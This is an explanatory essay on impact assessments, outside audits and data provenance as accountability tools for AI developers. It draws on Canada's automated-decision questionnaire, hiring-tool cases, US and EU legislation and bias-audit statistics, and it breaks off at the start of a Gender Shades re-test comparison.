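# Impact assessments, audits and data provenance as ways to hold AI developers accountable

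## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

Impact assessments, audits and data provenance records are three tools for making developers of artificial intelligence (AI) answer for their systems and the data behind them. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may harm, how, and what the company will do about it. The company usually writes its own assessment before releasing the system. An audit examines a company's systems, claims or practices against stated criteria. A data provenance record describes where data came from, who made it, on what terms others may use it and how it has changed. Impact assessment came to AI from environmental and privacy regulation, and auditing came from finance and product safety.

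Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from large amounts of text. An employer uses the model to score four thousand résumés, and a recruiter reads only the top fifty. A well-qualified applicant ranks three hundredth and hears nothing more. The company is the model's developer, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Accountability concerns whether the developer or the deployer owes the applicant an explanation, and who could make them give one.

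### Accountability as a relationship

Politicians and companies use the word "accountability" loosely, for openness, fairness, responsibility and good management in general. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration professor Mark Bovens, defines it narrowly enough to test whether European Union institutions had the accountability deficits that critics saw in them. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applying this definition to an AI company means looking for an actor, a forum it answers to, a duty to explain, and possible consequences.

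The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be fines, a veto over the actor's decision or the loss of a reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a particular case, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. A developer that publishes a two-hundred-page safety report is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers.

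Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective. The actor explains what it has already done, and consulting people beforehand is a different activity. Impact assessments fit this account poorly because companies write them before anyone has come to harm. But Bovens allows that actors who expect a forum to judge them badly adjust their conduct in advance, and an assessment written before release can do some good in this way. A company has little reason to adjust if nobody will read its assessment critically.

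Researchers on algorithms have adopted the definition with some changes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) turns it into questions about who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. None has an obvious answer in the hiring case, because the applicant has no contract with the developer and may not know that it exists. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. This addition is useful because a scheme with only a company and a regulator leaves out the applicant.

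In one recurring failure, the actor serves as its own forum. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues found such arrangements when they compared proposed impact assessments for AI with older kinds in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). For example, a company that commissions a study of its effects on human rights also decides which findings to act on. Defenders of such studies reply that the public is another forum, since it can boycott or shame the company. The public can do this, but it has no power to demand an answer and can judge only what it gets to see.

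### Three tools, three questions

An impact assessment starts with what might go wrong, and for whom. The developer of the hiring model might write that it could mark down people with gaps in their employment, and describe the tests it ran and the uses it advises against. The employer might write a second assessment about its own applicants. Both would have to choose something to measure. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study by the American research institute Data & Society, uses a hiring example to distinguish impacts from harms. A difference in error rates between men and women is an impact, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. Metcalf and colleagues describe impacts as proxies that are convenient for the people who must compare and judge systems, but that can become very different from what people suffer. An assessment supplies an explanation, the third of Bovens's four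 parts, but whether there is a body to receive it depends on the law or contract behind the assessment.

An auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true, such as a claim to employers that its model gives equally qualified applicants equal scores whatever their names. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested for this kind of bias. They built 210 résumés for 14 job roles, varied the names while holding the qualifications fixed, and ran them through four language models. They found little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames that signal caste. They also asked for the judgement in six different forms, such as a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. When a model had to choose between two résumés, the order in which it received them significantly affected its choice. An auditor who checked only the claim about names would have confirmed it,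 but would have missed that applicants could lose out because of résumé order.

An audit needs a stated claim or standard to check against, whereas an impact assessment is more open-ended and may cover consequences that nobody has promised to avoid. An audit is also broader than an evaluation, which here means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors of the most capable models to use non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. That work includes testing the model, reading governance records and interviewing staff. In Bovens's terms, an auditor questions and judges, but somebody else, such as a regulator, customer or insurer, usually has to impose the consequences.

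Provenance records show where a model's data came from, such as whether the training text included résumés copied from job sites and whether the people who wrote them agreed. If the developer adapted the model using past hiring decisions, the records also show whose decisions they were. This matters because a firm that seldom hired women would have passed that pattern on to the model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, proposes that the record for such a system should list the documents it searches, the licences on its sources, the data used to calibrate its scores and the groups of cases on which it is known to fail. Data & Society describe how datasets lose this kind of context as teams reuse them, until the people building a model may know relatively little about how the data was collected.

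*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which also uses Bovens's model, distinguishes between records *from* a system, such as logs of the scores it gave, and records *about* it, which cover its training data and how people commissioned, built and tested it. Both kinds can serve as evidence when someone holds a developer to account. A provenance record does not make a developer answer to anyone, but a developer without one may be unable to answer even when a court orders it to.

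### Why developer and deployer must be kept apart

The deployer sees the people affected. It knows who applied, whom it rejected and, in time, how the people it hired turned out. The developer has the model, the training data and the test results. Neither can give a full account alone, and in practice there are often more than two companies involved. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems that combine one firm's résumé reader with another's ranking software and an employer's own cut-off scores. They set out who controls what:

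| Party | Controls | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and vendors | The design of the algorithm and its customisation | Limited data; little view of how employers use the tool |
| Employers | The choice of vendor and the settings | Cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm; little technical expertise |
| Applicants and unions | Complaints, challenges and, sometimes, opting out | No access to scoring methods or filters |
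| Auditors | Independent examination | Limited access to proprietary systems and training data |

Sharma and Molamohammadi's main point is that bias can arise from how components are combined. A résumé reader that shows no bias when tested alone may still contribute to discrimination once an employer pairs it with a particular ranking program and threshold, and each company can sincerely believe that it has complied with the law. An experiment by Roy and colleagues supports this. They conclude that readiness for use depends on the whole configured system, including its instructions, screening rules and answer format, so a developer's tests of the bare model cannot establish how the employer's version will behave. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

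Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the responsible person inside a large organisation "the problem of many hands". One remedy is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it assign blame internally. That works less well when the people involved work for different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers often withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, and may not realise they have created a risk. It proposes leaving the main responsibility with the user of the system, but allocating some to suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

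Legislators have divided the duties in different ways. New York City's law on automated hiring tools puts every obligation on the employer, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can refuse to take part in the required audit by citing trade secrets. The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both the employer and the developer, which it calls a "provider". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, so an employer that extensively retrained the hiring model might take on a developer's duties.

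Colorado also divides the duties between developers and the companies that deploy their systems. The Colorado legislature's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers employment, housing, lending, insurance and other fields, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, developers must tell deployers the system's intended uses, its known limits and the categories of its training data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the employer must tell applicants it uses such technology and, after a rejection, describe in plain language what part the technology played. If discrimination is found, the developer and the employer share liability in proportion to their fault. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that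 neither can use a contract to shift liability arising solely from its own actions.

Existing discrimination law may reach developers even without such statutes. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending American case in which job applicants allege that screening tools from the software company Workday disadvantaged people based on race, age and other grounds. Workday sells the tools to employers, who make the hiring decisions, but the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief arguing that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. If that view prevails, developers of hiring software will find it harder to claim that they merely supply a neutral tool.

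### Who does the examining

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional terms for audits according to who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, or someone that partner hires, typically checks that the company has kept to its contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the company, usually against existing standards. For the hiring model, the developer's own testers would be first-party auditors, an employer trying it out before purchase would be a second party, and a regulator would be a third.

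Writers on AI do not keep to these meanings. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), second-party auditors are consultancies under contract to the developer. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also applies the term to another team inside the same company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls independent auditors "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not, and it includes journalists in the second group. Raji and colleagues, however, observe that auditing convention does not count journalists' investigations as audits. A consultant paid by the developer may be called a second party, an external auditor or a third party, depending on the author.

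Raji and colleagues conclude that one should judge an audit by how it is arranged rather than by its label, and this seems right. It matters who chose the auditor, who pays and what the auditor may see. A third-party auditor must be independent of the company and reach a conclusion that others can rely on. People disagree about how far a firm that the developer selects and pays can meet that description.

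Data & Society uses Bovens's terms to describe the weaknesses of two kinds of outside review. A third party is an outsider who sees only a system's outputs. These researchers can judge a company, but it has no duty to respond to them, which makes them a forum without an actor. A second party is a hired outsider with deeper access. These auditors get answers, but they report to their client, so there is an actor without a forum. First-party work has the best access but serves the developer's own purposes.

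### From public agencies to general-purpose models

Between about 2016 and 2020, much of the debate was about systems that public agencies used to make decisions about people. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using historical records from Broward County, Florida, because it had no access to the program itself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that helps child-welfare staff screen calls went through internal reviews, a fairness audit, an ethics audit and a hostile outside study, which reached conflicting conclusions. The Gender Shades project examined commercial products, comparing how accurately several companies' facial analysis services worked across race and gender. Governments also began to write rules for their own purchases, such as Canada's scored questionnaire for federal agencies. Public agencies,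 at least, already have to answer to voters and the courts.

General-purpose models have made private developers the main actors. One developer's model may now underlie hiring tools, medical software and customer service at thousands of organisations, and the developer does not answer to voters. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on developers because they control the model's basic behaviour, and an improvement there carries through to everything built on it. Lawmakers have also turned to developers. The EU now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Illinois has passed a law that, according to 葉, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

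The debate over these measures has four main positions. Advocates of impact assessment want developers to think through the likely harms, and commit themselves in writing, while they can still change the system. Advocates of outside audits argue that a company's account of itself deserves little trust until someone independent has checked it. Others give priority to training data, arguing that nobody can judge a model, or pay the people whose work went into it, without knowing what data the developer used. Sceptics of all three measures fear that developers will produce the documents, satisfy the formal rules and carry on as before. These positions overlap. For example, Raji and colleagues argue for more outside scrutiny but also think that audits alone are unlikely to bring about accountability.

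## The case for written impact assessments before release

Advocates of impact assessment argue that a developer can find and correct problems before release more easily than others can afterwards. Before release, the developer of a hiring model can inspect the training data, run test résumés through the model and retrain it if people with gaps in their employment score badly. After release, an employer can only adjust the settings or stop using the model, and a rejected applicant can do neither. Months may pass before anyone outside the company sees enough rejections to notice a pattern, and the jobs will have gone to other people by then.

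A written assessment makes awkward questions harder to avoid, because someone in the company has to state what the system is for, whom it affects and what would count as failure while it is still practical to change its plans. The document is also dated evidence. If a developer wrote that its model might mark down people with career gaps and promised to test for this, a court can later ask to see the tests. The court can also ask how thoroughly a developer looked for problems if it wrote that it foresaw none.

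A weakness of the argument is that the developer knows the model but not how each employer will use it. Most schemes therefore have the deployer write some or all of the assessment, and much of the practical experience comes from public agencies assessing systems they bought or built for themselves.

### From environmental review to algorithms

The main precedent is the environmental impact statement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American federal agencies must study how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to software that helps public agencies make decisions about people. They concede that environmental statements have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies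 more sensitive to environmental values and keeping the public informed about technical matters.

Their proposal has seven steps:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system". Too broad a definition would cover a spell-checker, and too narrow a one would miss software that assigns children to schools.
2. It tells the public about each system it uses or wants, including the system's purpose, its reach, the rules for its use and the timetable.
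3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with them. It writes a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else.
4. It sets out how outside researchers will be able to examine the system once it is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments on all of this before the agency commits itself.
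6. Anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
7. The agency repeats the exercise regularly, perhaps every two years.

The fifth and sixth steps set the proposal apart from the data protection impact assessments that European privacy law already required. Organisations do not have to publish those, and no outside researcher reviews them. Reisman and colleagues feared that without a right of challenge, agencies would complete the assessment as a formality and then ignore it. In Bovens's terms, they were trying to provide a forum as well as an explanation.

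Reisman and colleagues also wanted impact assessments to cover systems that an agency gets for free. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists revealed the arrangement. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment would have led to a more rigorous review before the police used the platform, and possibly to its rejection.

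The proposal relies largely on the agency's leverage as a buyer. Before signing a contract, an agency can insist that the vendor waive trade secrecy over its testing and validation, and can go elsewhere if the vendor refuses. Nobody has the same leverage over a private developer that releases a general-purpose model to the whole market. For such a developer, a legislature would have to create the comment period and the right of challenge. The American and European laws described below do not include a public comment period on individual assessments.

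### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to assess automated decision systems before they go live. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, covers systems that make or assist administrative decisions about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department using the system answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data carry the most risk points (55), followed by questions about the decision's effects on people and the environment (52). Departments earn mitigation points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second version.

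The risk points add up to a raw score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties.

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table combines the current score bands with the main duties in the government's November 2024 draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

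| Level | Score | Final decision | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | System may decide alone | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | System may decide alone | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | A human | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | A human | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

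Suppose a system scores 88 of the 169 risk points, or 52%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79%), but one more point brings it just over 80%, and the department then deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves 74.8 risk points, or 44%, which puts the system in Level II.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision when a system is rated Level III, but not when it is rated Level II. Staff must still be able to override a Level II system. At Level II, an assistant deputy minister approves the system instead of the deputy head, and staff training doesn't have to recur or cover the technical side of the system. At both levels, the department must have an expert review the system and must explain refusals to the people concerned. The 2023 version of the directive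 also required a human decision and the deputy head's approval at Level III but not at Level II.

The deduction is reasonable in principle, since a department that builds in safeguards has reduced the risk, but the rule is crude. The deduction applies in full or not at all, and it moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%. Within that range, a single mitigation point can decide whether a human must make the final decision, and the department can earn that point for an unrelated step, such as consulting another office.

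A department can also get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer to a question, because it must then choose the option with the fewest points. A department that knows little about its vendor's model may therefore score lower than one that has studied the same model and found problems, although it also gets no mitigation points for safeguards it cannot confirm.

### How one hiring tool reached Level I

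A published assessment of a hiring tool shows how much a few answers can affect the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to use software from Knockri to score recorded interviews with about 350 job candidates. The software transcribes each candidate's answers, looks for descriptions of work-related behaviour and calculates the share of behaviours on a prepared list that the candidate mentioned. In the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the human resources staff running the project gave it a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 28, which put it in Level I.

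The form dates from before the 2025 changes. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has the same number of mitigation questions as this form and gives maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. On those figures, the raw score was 26%, just inside Level II. The mitigation score was 80.4%, and one point fewer would have missed the deduction, which lowered the system's score to 22% and moved it to Level I. Under the 2023 directive, Level II would have required an expert review, a notice to candidates and an analysis of effects on different groups, none of which Level I required. The deduction does not change the level when the score is further from a boundary. Another Government of Canada assessment fell from 54 points to 46 and remained at Level II.

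At least two of the 37 mitigation points look doubtful. The team claimed one for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but described that assessment in the future tense and gave an estimated completion date. It claimed another for removing identifying details from personal information, but the method it described was deleting the records after five years or on request. Losing either point would have lowered the mitigation score to 78%, which earns no deduction, and put the system in Level II.

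The risk answers are also open to question. The team answered "No" when asked whether the system used personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates' voices, which the same form elsewhere calls personal information. It also answered that the system would not create or worsen barriers for disabled people. However, the separate privacy assessment listed nine potential risks, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. These included bias against candidates because of disability or cultural differences, scoring criteria that candidates might not understand, and limited means of redress. The assessment expected safeguards to reduce the risks to a low or acceptable level.

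None of this proves that the pilot treated anyone unfairly. Human resources advisers were to review every candidate regardless of score, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment or appeal. These safeguards went beyond what Level I required, but a later project could give similar answers, receive the same level and omit the safeguards.

The case also shows why errors in self-scoring are hard to correct from within. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and oversees other departments' compliance with the directive, so one part of it answered questions that another part had written. Under the 2024 draft, expert reviewers would examine the impact assessment as well as the system, which would help. But Level I projects need no expert review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the reviewers most likely to notice the mistake. Outsiders can find the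 weak answers in this case only because Canada requires departments to publish them, which supports requiring written assessments, provided they are public.

### What the law requires of private companies

Canada's directive binds federal departments. Rules for private companies are newer, and in December 2026 they are patchy.

The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using them. The assessment must describe how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they may suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify a national regulator of the results. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that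 use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that scores résumés does not have to write an assessment, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The developer of that software must instead manage risks throughout the system's life. The EU has postponed these high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Colorado has dropped its requirement for impact assessments. Its 2024 AI Act would have required them annually for high-risk systems, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay its start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law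 firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), attributes the change to worries about over-regulation and cites the EU's decision to delay its own Act as a sign of the same worries.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, lists the provisions that were removed: the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the deployer's risk-management programme and impact assessment, and reports to the attorney general. People who receive an adverse decision keep limited rights to correct their data and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider the decision. Colorado has in effect replaced analysis before a tool is used with explanation after it has affected someone. An explanation may well be more useful to an individual applicant than an assessment in a company's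 files. But an explanation of one rejection will rarely reveal that a tool disadvantages a whole group, and deployers no longer have to check for that under this law before they use the tool.

California privacy regulations in force since 1 January 2026 require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to write a risk assessment before they begin certain kinds of processing. These include using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, in fields such as employment, and using personal information to train such technology. The training category can cover developers as well as deployers. The business weighs the benefits against the risks to privacy, and must review its assessment at least every three years. If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027. The privacy agency receives summary information and a signed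 attestation, and can demand the full assessment. The public sees it only if the business chooses to publish it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, places similar duties on large frontier developers from 1 January 2027.

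The argument that only the developer knows enough to assess a model is strongest for catastrophic risks. Before release, outsiders cannot find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon unless the developer tells them or gives them access. But the Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could therefore comply fully without considering how its model affects job applicants.

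### Impacts and the harms people suffer

Metcalf and colleagues see the gap between impacts and harms as the main difficulty with impact assessment. In their account, an effect becomes an "impact" only when the people running the assessment agree to count it and agree on how to measure it. Those people are usually experts, officials and the company itself, and the assessment may not record an injury that does not fit their chosen measures.

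Environmental reviews can also miss the effect that matters most to the people living in the area. The environmental assessment for a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, did not anticipate how the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Reisman and colleagues report that residents eventually won a multi-million-dollar settlement.

The Knockri form contains a smaller example. The team wrote that the tool would have little or no effect on candidates' economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same whatever selection method an employer uses. This reasoning holds for candidates as a group, but it leaves out the possible harm to a candidate who would have got the job if the software had understood their answer.

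The usual reply is to involve the people affected, because they know things about their own lives that assessors do not. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to talk to affected communities even before the formal comment period, and to let them suggest researchers they trust and help frame the questions. In the hiring case, an applicants' group might ask how the model treats someone who stopped work to care for a parent, which a developer testing only for differences between men and women could easily miss. *Assembling Accountability*, the Data & Society study, treats public access to an assessment and public consultation while it is being made as separate components. Publishing a finished assessment gives the public access but does not change who decides which impacts it covers.

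Participation is easy to do badly. The Knockri team earned both available points for consultation by talking to internal offices, academics and international organisations, but it listed no group representing job candidates. Canada's current form requires more detail, including whether the consultation revealed concerns and how the department will address them, but consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could consult nobody and still earn the 15% deduction from the other 67.

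Money is another obstacle. Reisman and colleagues warn that relying on outsiders can become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggest setting aside public funds to pay them. Developers of general-purpose models also have difficulty deciding whom to consult. A city buying software for its schools can find the parents and teachers, but the developer of a language model that thousands of businesses will adapt cannot identify everyone who might one day apply for a job, a loan or a flat, and a panel of a few dozen people cannot speak for them all. Consultation probably works best when deployers do it, because they can identify the affected people more easily. By then, however, the developer has made many of the important choices. A developer could partly address this by updating its own assessment as deployers report what they learn, but contracts and trade secrecy often obstruct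 such reporting.

### What an assessment can establish

A dated assessment is good evidence of what its author considered and promised. It can show that a developer knew about a risk before release, or that the developer named a safeguard and a person responsible for it. Anyone with access to the assessment can later compare its predictions with what happened. Even a poor assessment is useful, as the Knockri form demonstrates, because a bad written answer is easier to challenge than no answer.

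Because a written assessment can be used in lawsuits, companies have a reason to word it carefully. A frank paragraph about possible discrimination could help an applicant's lawyer. Under Colorado's original Act, however, a company needed an impact assessment, among other things, to claim a safe harbour against enforcement by the attorney general. A company in that position wants a document that is thorough enough to earn the protection but too bland to be quoted in court. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst has argued that firms' discretion over how they carry out such duties weakens the whole approach. Legislators could shield candid assessments from use in lawsuits, but they would then give up much of the record that made written assessments attractive.

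An assessment is also a forecast, and it can be wrong. Amsterdam assessed and adjusted a model for screening welfare applications at length and still found bias when it tried the model on real cases. A worrying assessment also does not necessarily stop a system from being used. In Canada, the highest possible score leads to more duties and a decision by the Treasury Board, but the directive does not forbid a system outright at any score.

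Above all, an assessment cannot show that its own factual claims are true. The team assessing Knockri's software called algorithmic bias a minimal concern, partly because the company's documents said its predictions were equally accurate across demographic groups. The team planned to check this during the pilot "when technically feasible". The assessment's finding on bias rests largely on the vendor's claims until someone independent of Knockri tests the software.

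## The case for audits by outsiders

Advocates of outside audits think that a vendor's own documents, such as Knockri's, are weak evidence even if the vendor is honest. A developer has usually spent heavily on its model and wants to release it before competitors release theirs. People who have worked on a system for a year also come to share the assumptions built into it. Brundage and colleagues, who argue that developers should not be "grading their own homework", describe how such teams can stop voicing doubts, and how companies press their safety staff to narrow an investigation or approve a release early.

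Outsiders cannot check everything for themselves because developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could itself help that person. Competitors could benefit from details of training methods, and publishing the résumés in a hiring dataset would expose applicants' personal information. Readers of a published test report also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out its worst results. Advocates of outside audits conclude that someone independent must examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Investors already rely on auditors in this way, trusting their opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the underlying records.

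Audits could also help companies that buy or build AI. A thousand employers considering the same hiring model cannot each investigate it, but they can all read one auditor's report. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as one that paid for thorough testing. An auditor that works with several developers can also recognise a problem at one developer that it has already seen at another.

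Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, whose outside auditors did not prevent catastrophic failures. The case for independent audits is strong, but an independent auditor may still not be thorough enough.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the developer of the hiring model claims that it treats men and women alike, and brings in an auditor to check. They first agree on the scope. The audit might cover the model alone, the finished product or the product as one employer has set it up, and the answer could differ for each. A company can pass a narrow audit while a serious problem lies just outside its scope, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope as they learn more.

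The auditor then needs criteria. "Treats men and women alike" could mean that the model selects them at equal rates, or that it gives the same score to résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. A model can meet one standard and fail the other, so an auditor who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick whichever one the model meets. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and thresholds for success in advance, as scientists do when they preregister a study.

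For the hiring model, the auditor might also need access to the software, the employer's settings, past decisions and the applicants' sex, if recorded. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

The auditor runs its tests and compares the results with the developer's records. It also checks that the version it received is the one customers use. The developer should not watch the tests or keep the questions, since it could later train the model to answer them.

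The auditor drafts its findings from this evidence and sends them to the company, which can correct factual errors and supply anything the auditor missed. This step is fair, but it also lets the company argue for gentler wording. Recording the company's objections and the auditor's answers allows readers to see what changed.

The final report should state the audit's scope, what the auditor left out and why, and the auditor's conclusions, reasoning and level of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, and publishing a redacted version or a summary.

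### Measuring bias in a hiring tool

A bias audit usually starts with selection rates. An auditor divides the number of people selected from a group by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67.

The best-known threshold for this figure is the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies set out in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. Impact ratios are also the main figures that New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to publish.

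The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied, so auditors also calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the tool really selected both groups at the same rate. The table gives three invented cases.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.67 | about 0.02 |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.67 | about 0.47 |
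| 1,350 of 5,000 (27%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 0.90 | about 0.001 |

In the case with 200 women and 200 men, the tool selected 100 of 400 people, or 25%. If both groups had that chance of being selected, the typical size of a random gap between them (the standard error) would be √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 4.3 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is 2.3 times as large, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in fifty.

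With 20 women and 20 men, the standard error rises to 13.7 points. The 10-point gap is smaller than the typical random gap, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. An exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.72.

The auditor can report that women among the 400 applicants got through at a lower rate than men, and that chance is an unlikely explanation. This gives the employer good reason to look for the cause. But the auditor cannot yet blame the tool, because the women and men who applied may have differed in experience or in the jobs they sought. The figure also does not prove unlawful discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the selection method measures something the job requires. The size of the disadvantage is uncertain too. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.47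 to 0.94, so the true ratio could be above the four-fifths line.

For the 40 applicants, the auditor can report only that there is too little data. The interval runs from about 0.22 to 2.0, so the results are compatible both with a tool that heavily favours men and with one that favours women two to one. An employer would mislead applicants by advertising this as an audit that found "no statistically significant bias". A critic would also be wrong to cite the ratio of 0.67 as proof of bias.

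In the case with 10,000 applicants, the tool passes the four-fifths rule although the difference in selection rates is almost certainly real. Under the 1978 guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 therefore leaves out information needed to apply the guidelines.

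When there are too few applicants to analyze, auditors can create test résumés that differ only in the name, as Roy and colleagues did. This also isolates the effect of the name, which real hiring data rarely do. But test résumés may not resemble the employer's actual applicants, so a thorough audit would use both test résumés and real data. Neither method shows whether the tool finds good employees, since even a tool that picked people at random would have an expected impact ratio of 1.

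### Gender Shades and the re-test

The audit that did most to popularise this kind of comparison was done without confidential access. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

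Microsoft's product was wrong about 6.3% of the faces overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The other two products misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women. An auditor who compared only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have missed the full size of the problem. Auditors can also underestimate a disparity if they calculate impact ratios by sex and by race but never for the two together.

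In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

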